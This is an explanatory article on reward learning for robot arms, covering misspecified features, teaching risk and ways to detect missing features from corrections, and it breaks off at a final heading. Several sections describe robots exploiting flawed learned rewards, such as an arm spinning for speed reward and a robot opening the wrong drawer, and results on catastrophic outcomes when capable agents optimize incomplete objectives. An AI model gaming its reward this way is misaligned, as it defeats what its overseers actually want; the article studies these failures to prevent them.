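# When a robot's features do not match what people care about: misspecified features and representation alignment in reward learning

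## How a robot learns a reward from features, and how the features can be wrong

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers what a person wants from what that person does. The robot represents what it infers as a reward, which assigns each possible behaviour a number, higher for better, and then plans the behaviour with the highest number. Researchers use this approach because writing the right reward by hand is often too hard, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). Most of these robots compute the reward from a short list of features rather than from raw camera images. Features are measurable aspects of a situation, such as the distance to a laptop or the tilt of a cup, and the robot learns only how much each one counts. A short list lets the robot learn from a handful of human inputs, but it also prevents the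 robot from learning about any aspect of the task that the list leaves out. Features are misspecified when no way of weighting them reproduces what the person wants.

The standard example in this research is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop while a person sits nearby. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the arm brings a mug down from a cabinet to a table. It may hold the mug at an angle that will spill the coffee, or carry it higher above the table than the person likes. Either way, the person has a reason to push the arm, and the robot has to work out what the person meant by it.

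### Features, weights and the linear reward

A feature is a formula. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a seven-jointed arm three of them. One adds up the squared speed of the motion. Another adds up the distance to the table at every moment of the path. The last stays at zero until the arm comes within a set radius of the laptop, and grows as the arm gets closer. Each path ξ therefore has a list of feature totals, written Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

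R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … = θ · Φ(ξ)

The numbers θ are the reward weights. A positive weight means the person wants more of that feature, and a negative weight means they want less. Many robotics papers instead use a cost, which is the same sum with the sign flipped, so the robot looks for the path with the lowest cost. Doubling every weight doesn't change the best path, so researchers usually restrict the overall size of θ and care only about the weights' proportions.

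This form is old but is still the working assumption. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) both use a linear reward over features, which an engineer may write by hand, a network may learn from data, or a large language model may propose from a task description. Both papers then take the resulting list of features as given. Such lists have become much easier to get, but they may still be wrong.

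A representation is everything that a robot or person uses to describe a situation when judging it. A feature list is one kind of representation, and a learned neural encoding is another. A person's representation may not match the robot's.

### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as evidence

The robot must infer θ from the person's behaviour because it cannot observe θ directly. Jeon and colleagues showed that very different kinds of behaviour can be treated as the person picking an option from a set, where the pick is roughly the best one by the person's own reward. In a comparison, the robot shows two paths and the person names the better one. In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task, and the options are all the paths they could have shown. In a correction, the person changes what the robot is already doing, and if the correction is physical, the options are all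 the pushes they could have given. Pressing the off switch also fits, since it means the person prefers a halted robot to whatever was coming next. With a linear reward and a person who never errs, a single comparison rules out the half of the possible weights under which the rejected path scores higher.

People do err, so the standard assumption is softer. The noisily rational model has people choose better behaviours more often, with probability growing exponentially in reward:

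P(ξ | θ) = exp(β θ · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ · Φ(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options ξ′. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well, from choosing at random when β = 0 to always picking the best option as β approaches infinity. If one option has one more unit of reward than another, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it when β is 1, and about 20 times as likely when β is 3. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the maximum-entropy description (the one that adds the fewest assumptions) of someone whose choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities over θ after each observed choice.

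Researchers normally fix β in advance. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that in a simple repeated game, a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood weights takes the same actions even if its β is wrong, because the error only scales all the weights by the same factor. But with a fixed β, the robot treats every input as equally intelligible, even a push that makes no sense in terms of its features. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from the input itself. The basic model is still widely used. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch.

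For corrections, a full Bayesian calculation is too slow to run while someone has a hand on the arm. Losey and colleagues derived a shortcut:

1. The robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the endpoints where they were. It assumes that the person prefers the bent path ξ_H to the original ξ_R.
2. It looks for weights under which the bent path beats the original by as much as possible, with a quadratic penalty for moving far from the current estimate.
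3. Setting the derivative of that expression to zero gives the update: new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)), where α is a step size.

So the weights move in the direction of the change in features. If the push brought the coffee closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. If the weights define a cost instead of a reward, the plus sign becomes a minus. Losey and colleagues point out that two older methods, coactive learning and online maximum margin planning, use nearly the same rule, so its weaknesses are not specific to one paper. The main weakness is that every change in a known feature moves a weight, whether or not the person had that feature in mind.

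### A worked example

Each path has two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how close it comes to the laptop and one for how close it comes to the person. The person cares only about the second number, but the robot measures only the first, and its weight on that number starts at zero.

The robot plans a path with feature values (0.6, 0.9). The person pushes the arm away because hot coffee is coming at her, and the bent path has values (0.2, 0.1). The laptop happens to be on her side of the table, so the push also lowers closeness to the laptop, from 0.6 to 0.2. With step size 1, the cost the robot puts on laptop closeness becomes 0 − (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.4.

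Now the robot moves to a new room, where the laptop and the person are on opposite sides, and must choose between two paths.

| Path | Closeness to laptop | Closeness to person | Cost by the robot's new weight | Cost to the person (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old room, original plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| Old room, after the push | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| New room, first path | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
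| New room, second path | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.1 |

The robot takes the first path, because 0.04 is less than 0.28, and carries the coffee past the person. In the old room, it would have looked as if it had learned correctly.

More pushes of the same kind would not help. A penalty of any size for being close to the laptop favours the first path in the new room. Rewarding closeness instead would produce the right path there, but it would send the arm back to its original plan in the old room. A weight of zero leaves the robot indifferent in both. No weight works in both rooms, which is what it means for the features to be misspecified.

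Suppose instead that the robot had measured both features. The same push would have given it penalty weights of 0.4 for the laptop and 0.8 for the person. The two new paths would have total penalties of 0.68 and 0.36, so the robot would have taken the second. The weights would still be wrong, since the person does not mind about the laptop, but they would be good enough for this choice, and later corrections could improve them.

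Bobu and colleagues saw something very similar when they asked twelve participants to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person. From one starting position, some demonstrations also happened to keep well clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the only goal was to avoid the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations did not mislead the robot in this way. An earlier paper by the same group, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), illustrates the same failure with a correction. A woman pushes the arm away from herself, but the robot registers only that its distance to the table has changed, so it learns to move closer to the table.

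### Ways for the features to be wrong

The simplest error is a missing feature, as in the worked example. This error is hard to rule out because the designer of a household robot cannot list in advance everything that every owner will care about.

An irrelevant feature does less obvious harm. Strictly speaking, it does not make the features misspecified, because the robot can still reach the right reward by giving it a weight of zero. But the robot has to learn that weight from the demonstrations. If a wooden bowl sat next to the laptop in every demonstration, the data cannot show whether the person was avoiding the laptop or the bowl. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe the result as a spurious correlation, meaning a link between an irrelevant feature and good behaviour that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. They ask for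 a representation that captures everything relevant to the task and nothing else, and they state this requirement formally. They also use it to argue against replacing the list of features with raw observations. Raw observations may well contain everything the person cares about, but they contain so much else that the robot would need a huge and varied supply of human input to learn what matters.

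A feature can also be too narrow or too broad. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop but means electronics in general. A feature for closeness to laptops would be too narrow, because the robot would not keep the coffee away from a phone. A feature for closeness to any object would be too broad, because the arm would take detours around bowls and napkins that nobody minds it passing over.

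Features that a robot learned from data can also stop working in new settings. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot that learned a feature while a vase stood on top of a laptop. If the laptop is later somewhere else and the vase is where it was, the training data cannot show whether the feature should depend on the position of the laptop or the vase. Treating the feature as missing and learning a new one would work for a while, but the list of features would grow with every new setting, and a longer list creates more opportunities for spurious correlations.

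Hand-written features can also have a milder version of this problem. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up distances over the whole path, so the best motion was to drop to the table at once and stay there. Sensible demonstrations therefore looked sloppy by this measure, and a single one could leave the robot unsure what the person wanted. The robot learned the right weight from all twelve together, so a rough match between formula and intention can be good enough, given more data.

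All of these differ from having the right features but the wrong weights. Merker and colleagues describe someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot has a laptop feature, but the demonstrations contain too little information to determine its weight, so Merker and colleagues call the feature underspecified. Wrong weights can also come from clumsy pushes. Losey and colleagues found that people who mean to move a cup closer to the table often tilt it by accident. Their remedy is to update only the feature that the person most probably meant to change, which requires that feature to be on the robot's list. In the worked example, the robot would have chosen the laptop feature because it had no other candidate.

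Wrong weights and misspecified features can produce the same behavior, such as moving the cup over the laptop. They differ in whether more evidence can fix them. An informative demonstration or correction brings the weights closer to the truth if the features are right, but if the features are misspecified, it can only move the robot from one wrong reward to another.

### Why uncertainty over the weights does not help

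A robot can avoid some mistakes by keeping a probability for each candidate set of weights and acting with all of them in mind, rather than committing to one. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward for a world without lava, and a robot that follows it literally in a world with lava drives into it. A robot that also considers lava-avoiding rewards has a reason to be careful, because those rewards would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free world. But the paper adds that the uncertainty has to be of the right kind, and the lava-avoiding reward has to be among the candidates.

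If the truth is not among the robot's candidates, Bayes' rule still gives them probabilities that add up to one. Milli and colleagues rely on a classical guarantee that the estimate converges on the truth, which requires that the robot gave the truth some probability at the start. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that otherwise the probability concentrates on the candidates nearest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse a candidate predicts the data than the true process would. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the result for a finite list of candidates, where under standard conditions a single wrong candidate ends up with essentially all the probability.

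In the laptop example, suppose the robot starts by treating three costs for laptop closeness, +1, 0 and −1, as equally likely, and that β is 1. In the old room the person keeps choosing the path (0.2, 0.1) over (0.6, 0.9). After ten such choices the robot is about 85 per cent sure that the cost is +1, and after twenty about 97 per cent. It becomes confident in the wrong cost even though the true one, 0, was among the three it considered.

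More varied evidence does not fix this. Suppose the robot sees a hundred choices in the old room and a hundred in the new one, where the person always picks the path near the laptop. The robot becomes about 97 per cent sure that the cost is −1, meaning that the person likes coffee near the laptop. This is the opposite of its earlier conclusion, but it is still wrong, and the robot is just as confident in it.

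False confidence grows in the same way when the error is in the learner's model of how a person plans, rather than in what it can measure. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, the learner watched Alice put off a task with a deadline and assumed that she planned rationally apart from random noise. After six days it was very confident that she did not care about the task, although people often care a great deal about things they leave to the last minute.

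Bobu and colleagues say the fault is that these methods work out which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is. In the laptop example, the winning candidate, despite its 97 per cent, gives each pair of choices (one from each room) a probability of about 0.26, where coin flips would give 0.25. A robot that checked how well its best explanation predicts what people do, which is roughly what estimating β does, would have noticed from these data that it was barely doing better than guessing.

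## What missing and irrelevant features cost the learner

A robot with a missing feature may still behave well, because the feature may hardly matter or may happen to change together with one that the robot measures. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a learner can lose in the worst case when it imitates an expert teacher who describes the world with different features. Their measure of the mismatch, the teaching risk, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on what the teacher wants and what the learner can measure.

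### Teaching risk

The teacher's reward is a weighted sum of her features, with a weight vector w* of length 1. The learner receives these features only after a matrix A transforms them. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest. It can also combine features, so that the learner receives the sum of two features but neither one separately.

Each behaviour has an expected total for each of the teacher's features, with later moments counting for less. The learner looks for a behaviour whose totals match the teacher's as far as it can measure, which is what standard imitation algorithms do. If two behaviours differ only in ways that A turns into zero, the learner cannot tell them apart. The teaching risk is the most true reward that an undetectable difference of length 1 can carry:

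ρ(A; w*) = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

This risk is also the length of the part of w* that lies in the directions the learner cannot detect. When the risk is 0, the learner may still be missing many features, but none that affect the reward. In the coffee example, the risk is 1 because the person cared only about her own distance from the cup and the robot measured only the laptop's distance from it.

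Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the learner measures only the first feature. It cannot detect changes in the second feature, so v = (0, 1) and the risk is 0.8. If it measured only the second feature, the risk would be 0.6. If it measured only the sum of the two, it would miss only changes that raise one feature and lower the other by the same amount, and the risk would be (0.8 − 0.6)/√2, or about 0.14. A crude measurement that combines both important features can therefore be much safer than an exact measurement of one.

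Haug and colleagues prove that the gap in true reward between teacher and learner is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

Here ε is an upper limit on the mismatch between the learner's totals and the teacher's, as the learner measures them. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any difference that lies entirely in directions the learner can detect. If a sensor compresses a feature heavily, a tiny mismatch in the readings can correspond to a large real one, and dividing by σ(A) accounts for this. The last factor, diam μ(Π), is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two possible behaviours. Better imitation shrinks the first term but does not change the second.

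For example, suppose the possible feature totals fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, and the true reward weights the two features by 0.6 and 0.8. The teacher's best behaviour then has totals (0.6, 0.8) and a reward of 1. A learner that measures only the first feature can match its total of 0.6 and still have any total from −0.8 to 0.8 on the second. At worst its reward is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, which is 1.28 below the teacher's. The bound on this gap is the missing feature's weight times the disc's diameter, or 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

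The teacher's behaviour also looks wrong to this learner, because she scores 0.6 on the only feature it measures when she could have scored 1. Haug and colleagues show that, under a technical assumption about the set of possible behaviours, the truly best behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express whenever the risk is above zero. If the risk is small, that behaviour looks nearly optimal under at least one of those rewards.

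When a learner is missing features, a teacher who wants to avoid the worst outcome should sometimes demonstrate mediocre behaviour on purpose. Haug and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells with rewards rising from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right, and a learner that can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The best behaviour is to go right and step back and forth between the last two cells. But the learner can match this just as well by going left and stepping between the first two cells, where the rewards are lowest. If the teacher instead steps between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the worst the learner can do is step between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, where the rewards are higher than at the left end.

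### Choosing which feature to teach

Demonstrations leave the teaching risk unchanged, so Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add rows to A. A new row could be an extra sensor for a machine, or a hint to a human learner that some quantity matters. The teacher has to choose from a fixed list of teachable features, because if she could add any row, she would add w* itself, which would amount to telling the learner the reward. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, picks the feature that lowers the risk most, lets the learner train again on the demonstrations, and repeats.

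They tested it on simulated grids. In one experiment, a 20-by-20 grid had 100 features, one for each block of four cells, and the learners had random matrices with 1 to 100 rows. The lower the risk, the less the learners' performance varied. However, many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, and Haug and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is overly conservative. High-risk learners did best when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because they then needed to know of only one good place, however far away.

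On 100 random grids with 70 teachable features each, TRGREEDY did clearly better than teaching randomly chosen features. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature and chose the one that gave the best result, but that method is much slower and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

TRGREEDY requires the teacher to know both w* and what the learner cannot detect, and the owner of a household robot could not write down either. The teaching risk is therefore more useful for explaining why a robot fails than for fixing it at home, where people can instead teach a feature by guiding the robot's arm.

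### When an omission costs without limit

Haug and colleagues' bound on the loss is finite because possible behaviours can differ only by a limited amount. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when a reward that omits something people value can lead to unlimited loss. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's reward includes fewer than L attributes, and the robot increases that reward as far as it can.

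If this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could give up a little more of one, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward does mention, and score higher. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. For the person's utility to fall below any level one cares to name, the model needs two more conditions:

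- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

When both conditions hold, the result does not depend on which attributes the reward mentions or which algorithm the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the compactness condition fails, a robot can maximize some incomplete reward while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

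Suppose a person's utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), limited resources require a + b ≤ 0, and the robot's reward is a alone. At the start, both attributes are 0 and utility is −2. Once the robot raises a to 1 and b falls to −1, utility is about −3.1. At a = 5 it is about −148, and at a = 10 about −22,000. The harm grows because each additional unit of a benefits her less, while each additional unit of b lost hurts her more. If her utility were a + b, the same trades would do no harm. A reward that is linear in its features, as most of the robot rewards here are, can therefore produce this collapse only if the resource limits make the trades steadily worse.

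Several of the conditions are restrictive for a robot arm. The model assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, whereas an arm can often keep coffee away from a laptop and a person at once. The model also requires an attribute that can become extremely bad, but the loss is limited in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration, where a recommendation system trades off advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the highest possible utility is 20, and a system that maximizes the sum of the first two ends with a total of about 14.1.

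The model also assumes that nobody ever changes the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can help, as long as the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly. Under these conditions, small increases in the reward make the person better off if the reward covers the attributes they currently care about most. The robot could also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, but it would then have to protect things that nobody has listed.

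In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from different assumptions and derive catastrophic outcomes when very capable agents pursue a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They note that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount makes it both safe and useful. This suggests that a missing feature is most dangerous in a system that is very good at optimizing.

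A reward can also fail when it increases in everything the person values but trades those things off wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such rewards in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, a restaurant agent is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Such a reward exists whenever some efficient outcome (one where no attribute can rise without another falling) is bad enough for the person. Cross and colleagues prove only that these rewards exist and do not address how likely training is to produce one. For a robot with the right features, this is an error in the weights, which more demonstrations can correct.

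### Irrelevant features and causal confusion

Giving the learner every available feature would minimize teaching risk, because each new row in A can only reduce the set of differences the learner misses. But extra features also make the weights harder to learn, which teaching risk does not measure. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

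Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They produced runs of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert's behaviour. They then labelled the better run in each pair using the task's true reward, and trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The network's inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward, plus distractor features that did not affect it. They trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

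| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in the robots' training.

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The distractors included the angles and speeds of the joints. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network learned to give a small reward for speed. This hardly affected its accuracy on the test comparisons, which came from the same kinds of runs. But the robot learned to fold its arm and spin much faster than in any of those runs, so the small reward for speed added up to a high score. Removing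 all the distractors improved performance drastically, and the more of them Tien and colleagues left in, the worse the robot did.

Some failures persisted even after the distractors were removed. In Feeding, the network misused a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, so the network rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Itch Scratching, the robot still failed with more data and a larger network. It improved dramatically only when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The network could have worked this out from its existing inputs, but it had not learned to combine them.

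The same paper also tests a missing feature in a separate comparison on Feeding. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network had all the relevant inputs. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted inputs, so those inputs were enough to perform the task but not to learn its reward.

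Two natural remedies failed. Penalizing the robot for straying from the training data made its performance worse, and performance was still poor after 50 rounds of new comparisons on its latest behaviour. Results were better in HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal runs forward and the true reward depends almost entirely on one input, forward speed. There, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when given at least 7,140 comparisons. A computer generated all of these labels, but adding simulated human errors made the resulting behaviour worse while test accuracy stayed high.

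### Tests from 2026

More recent experiments show the same problem in rewards learned from camera images. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained rewards for moving the larger of two cubes in simulation. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. For picking up a cube, accuracy was 83.3% on images similar to the training data and 16.7% after they swapped the colours. For pulling one, it fell from 100% to 5.3%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so these rewards were relying on colour.

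Their remedy is to attach a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the learned representation, and training pushes the reward to explain the preference by differences along that direction. When they trained on four tasks together, accuracy after the colour swap was at least 96% on each. The variety of tasks contributed to this result, since the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. Without reasons, the four-task reward scored between 53% and 87%. A computer generated the reasons, and real people may give vaguer or less reliable ones.

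A reward model's high accuracy can hide a fault even when the robot's success rate is rising. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward model, Robometer, scored camera images against an instruction. Before training, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. When the failures were runs where the robot opened the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, little better than chance, so in effect the model barely measured which drawer had moved.

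Training on Robometer's reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion. An engineer who checked only the model's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed this problem.

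This robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of runs before training, whereas the spinning arm in Reacher had to reach unfamiliar states to exploit its reward. Opening the wrong drawer scored much higher than most of the robot's other failures, which made little progress, so training turned low-scoring failures into wrong-drawer openings as well as successes. Luo and colleagues could therefore predict the problem from the untrained robot's behaviour. In a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised wrong-object stacks only in that arrangement, from 20% to 69%.

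To fix this, they remove the irrelevant evidence from the images by re-rendering each run with every object the instruction does not mention back in its original place. They then score the run again. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

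## Detecting a missing feature from corrections the robot cannot explain

Researchers could measure these losses because they knew the true reward. A robot in someone's home does not know it, so it has to detect a missing feature from what the person does. Bobu and colleagues showed how a robot can do this from physical corrections in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), and extended the approach to demonstrations in 2020. If a correction or demonstration looks like an inefficient way to get anything the robot's features can describe, the person probably wanted something those features leave out, and the robot should learn little from it.

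Suppose a robot's only feature is the height of the cup above the table. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. If a person instead pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, most of their effort went into changing something other than its height, but the standard update rule still lowers the cup.

### Orders that no weights make best

Milli and colleagues had already proposed a simpler test in 2017. Suppose three actions have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weights that make the third action worse than the second also make the first better than the second, so the second is never the single best choice. A person who keeps ordering the second action is either making mistakes or cares about something the features leave out.

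In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot obeyed its first ten orders. For each one, it estimated the reward from that order alone and checked whether it would then have chosen the same action itself. If too few orders passed this check, the robot kept obeying instead of acting on its own estimate of the reward. This robot earned more reward than one without the test when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

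This test counts each order as either explicable or not, whereas situational confidence is a matter of degree. The idea of situational confidence comes from research on avoiding pedestrians. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used β, the number that normally describes how reliably people choose well, as the robot's confidence in its own predictions. Estimating β made the robot's paths safer and more efficient when a pedestrian was walking to a goal, or around an obstacle, that was missing from the robot's model. When the model fit the pedestrian's behavior well, a fixed β worked about as well as an estimated one.

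### Inferring weights and confidence together

A person who chooses carefully by a feature the robot lacks will look careless to the robot. Bobu and colleagues therefore treat a low β as a possible fault in the robot's features. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of weights θ and confidence β, and updates all of them after each input ξ:

new P(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) × old P(θ, β)

If some weights explain the input well, the probability concentrates on those weights and a high β. If none do, the probability spreads across all the weights at the lowest values of β. At β = 0, every behaviour is equally likely whatever the weights are, so the input does not change the robot's estimate of θ.

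This only works if θ has a fixed length. The noisily rational model depends on β and θ only through their product, so weights of (2, 0) with β = 1 predict the same behaviour as weights of (1, 0) with β = 2. Without a fixed length, the same input could get a high or a low β depending on the length of θ. Bobu and colleagues set the length to 1 so that values of β can be compared across different weights.

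In the coffee example, a length of 1 leaves the robot with two candidates, a cost of +1 or −1 on closeness to the laptop, because a weight of zero now amounts to β = 0. After a hundred choices in each room, a robot with β fixed at 1 assigned a probability of about 97 per cent to the person liking coffee near the laptop. Fitting β to the same choices instead gives about 0.8 for that candidate and 0 for the opposite one. If the robot had measured closeness to the person, that feature would have explained every choice, and β would have risen to its maximum allowed value.

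A real robot arm cannot do this calculation exactly, because it would have to compare each demonstration with every possible path. Bobu and colleagues approximated the calculation with 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sample paths, each the best path for a randomly chosen set of weights. They acknowledge that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, but it worked well in practice. The robot can do the calculation after the demonstration, so speed matters less than for corrections.

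### A fast estimate for corrections

The robot cannot do the joint calculation fast enough while someone is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues split it in two by assuming that the person first decides which feature values she wants and then looks for the easiest push that produces them. All pushes that produce the same feature values get the same reward from those features, whatever the weights, so the weights cancel out and only the person's effort distinguishes one such push from another.

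Effort here means the sum of the squared torques that the push puts on the joints. Let E be the effort the person used and E* the least effort that would have changed the features in the same way. Let k be the number of joint torques and λ the weight people give to saving effort. If a bell curve around the easiest push approximates the range of possible pushes, then

log P(push | β) = −βλ(E − E*) + (k/2) log β + constant

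Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate:

β = k / (2λ(E − E*))

For an arm with seven joints and λ = 1, if a person used an effort of 10 where 9.5 would have been enough, β is 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7. The push was close to the easiest way of changing the known features, so those features probably explain it. If 3 would have been enough, β is 7 / (2 × 7) = 0.5, and most of the effort did nothing that the robot can measure.

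The estimate also depends on how hard the person pushes. If the features change in proportion to the push, doubling the force multiplies both efforts by four. Efforts of 10 and 9.5 become 40 and 38, and β falls from 7 to 1.75. A firm push can therefore look less well explained than a gentle one in the same direction.

A value of β thus means little unless the robot can compare it with others. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whose aims they knew, and recorded the distribution of β when the robot had the relevant feature and when it didn't. The robot can use these two distributions to estimate the probability that its features explain a new push. The researchers did this separately for each feature, because people often change several features by accident.

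Researchers who infer the costs behind human movement have a similar problem. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) note that the error that counts as a good fit varies greatly between problems. They instead measure how far an observed motion is from the nearest motion that some choice of weights would make optimal. A large distance means that the list of candidate costs needs redesigning. This distance is easier to interpret than β because it is in the units of the motion. It is usually too hard to compute exactly, so they calculate upper and lower bounds.

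### Using the estimate

Bobu and colleagues multiply the step in the standard correction rule, written here for costs, by a fraction between 0 and 1:

new θ = old θ − α · [G₁ / (G₁ + G₀)] · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

G₁ is the probability, given β, that the known features explain the push, multiplied by how likely the new feature values are under the new weights. G₀ is the probability that they do not explain it, multiplied by how likely the same values would be if they were random noise around the robot's original plan. The new weights appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot solves it numerically.

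A fraction of 1 gives the standard rule, and a fraction of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. In the coffee example, a fraction of 0.1 would raise the penalty for being close to the laptop to 0.04 instead of 0.4. An engineer has to choose the width of the random noise carefully, because a value that is far too large or far too small pushes the fraction towards 1, and the robot learns from every correction again.

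Scaling the update is only one possible response. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights, a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask what she meant, perhaps by having her teach the missing feature separately. A robot doing a task for someone could discard the correction and carry on. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

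### Tests with demonstrations

In the demonstration study, twelve people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues knew whether the robot had the right feature in each of the four scenarios because they had told the participants what to prioritize.

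| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high confidence for ten of the twelve | Correct weights, fairly high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some, low confidence for others | Low confidence, slightly higher for avoiding the laptop |
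| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Correct weights, reasonably high confidence |

The first two scenarios went as Bobu and colleagues had predicted, and the other two exposed limits of the method. But even in the first scenario, the most probable β fell from 100 with one clean demonstration to about 1 with all twelve, because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop. The robot still inferred the right weights, with more confidence than from the single demonstration. A β threshold suited to clean demonstrations could therefore lead the robot to conclude wrongly from ordinary ones that a feature is missing.

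### Tests with corrections

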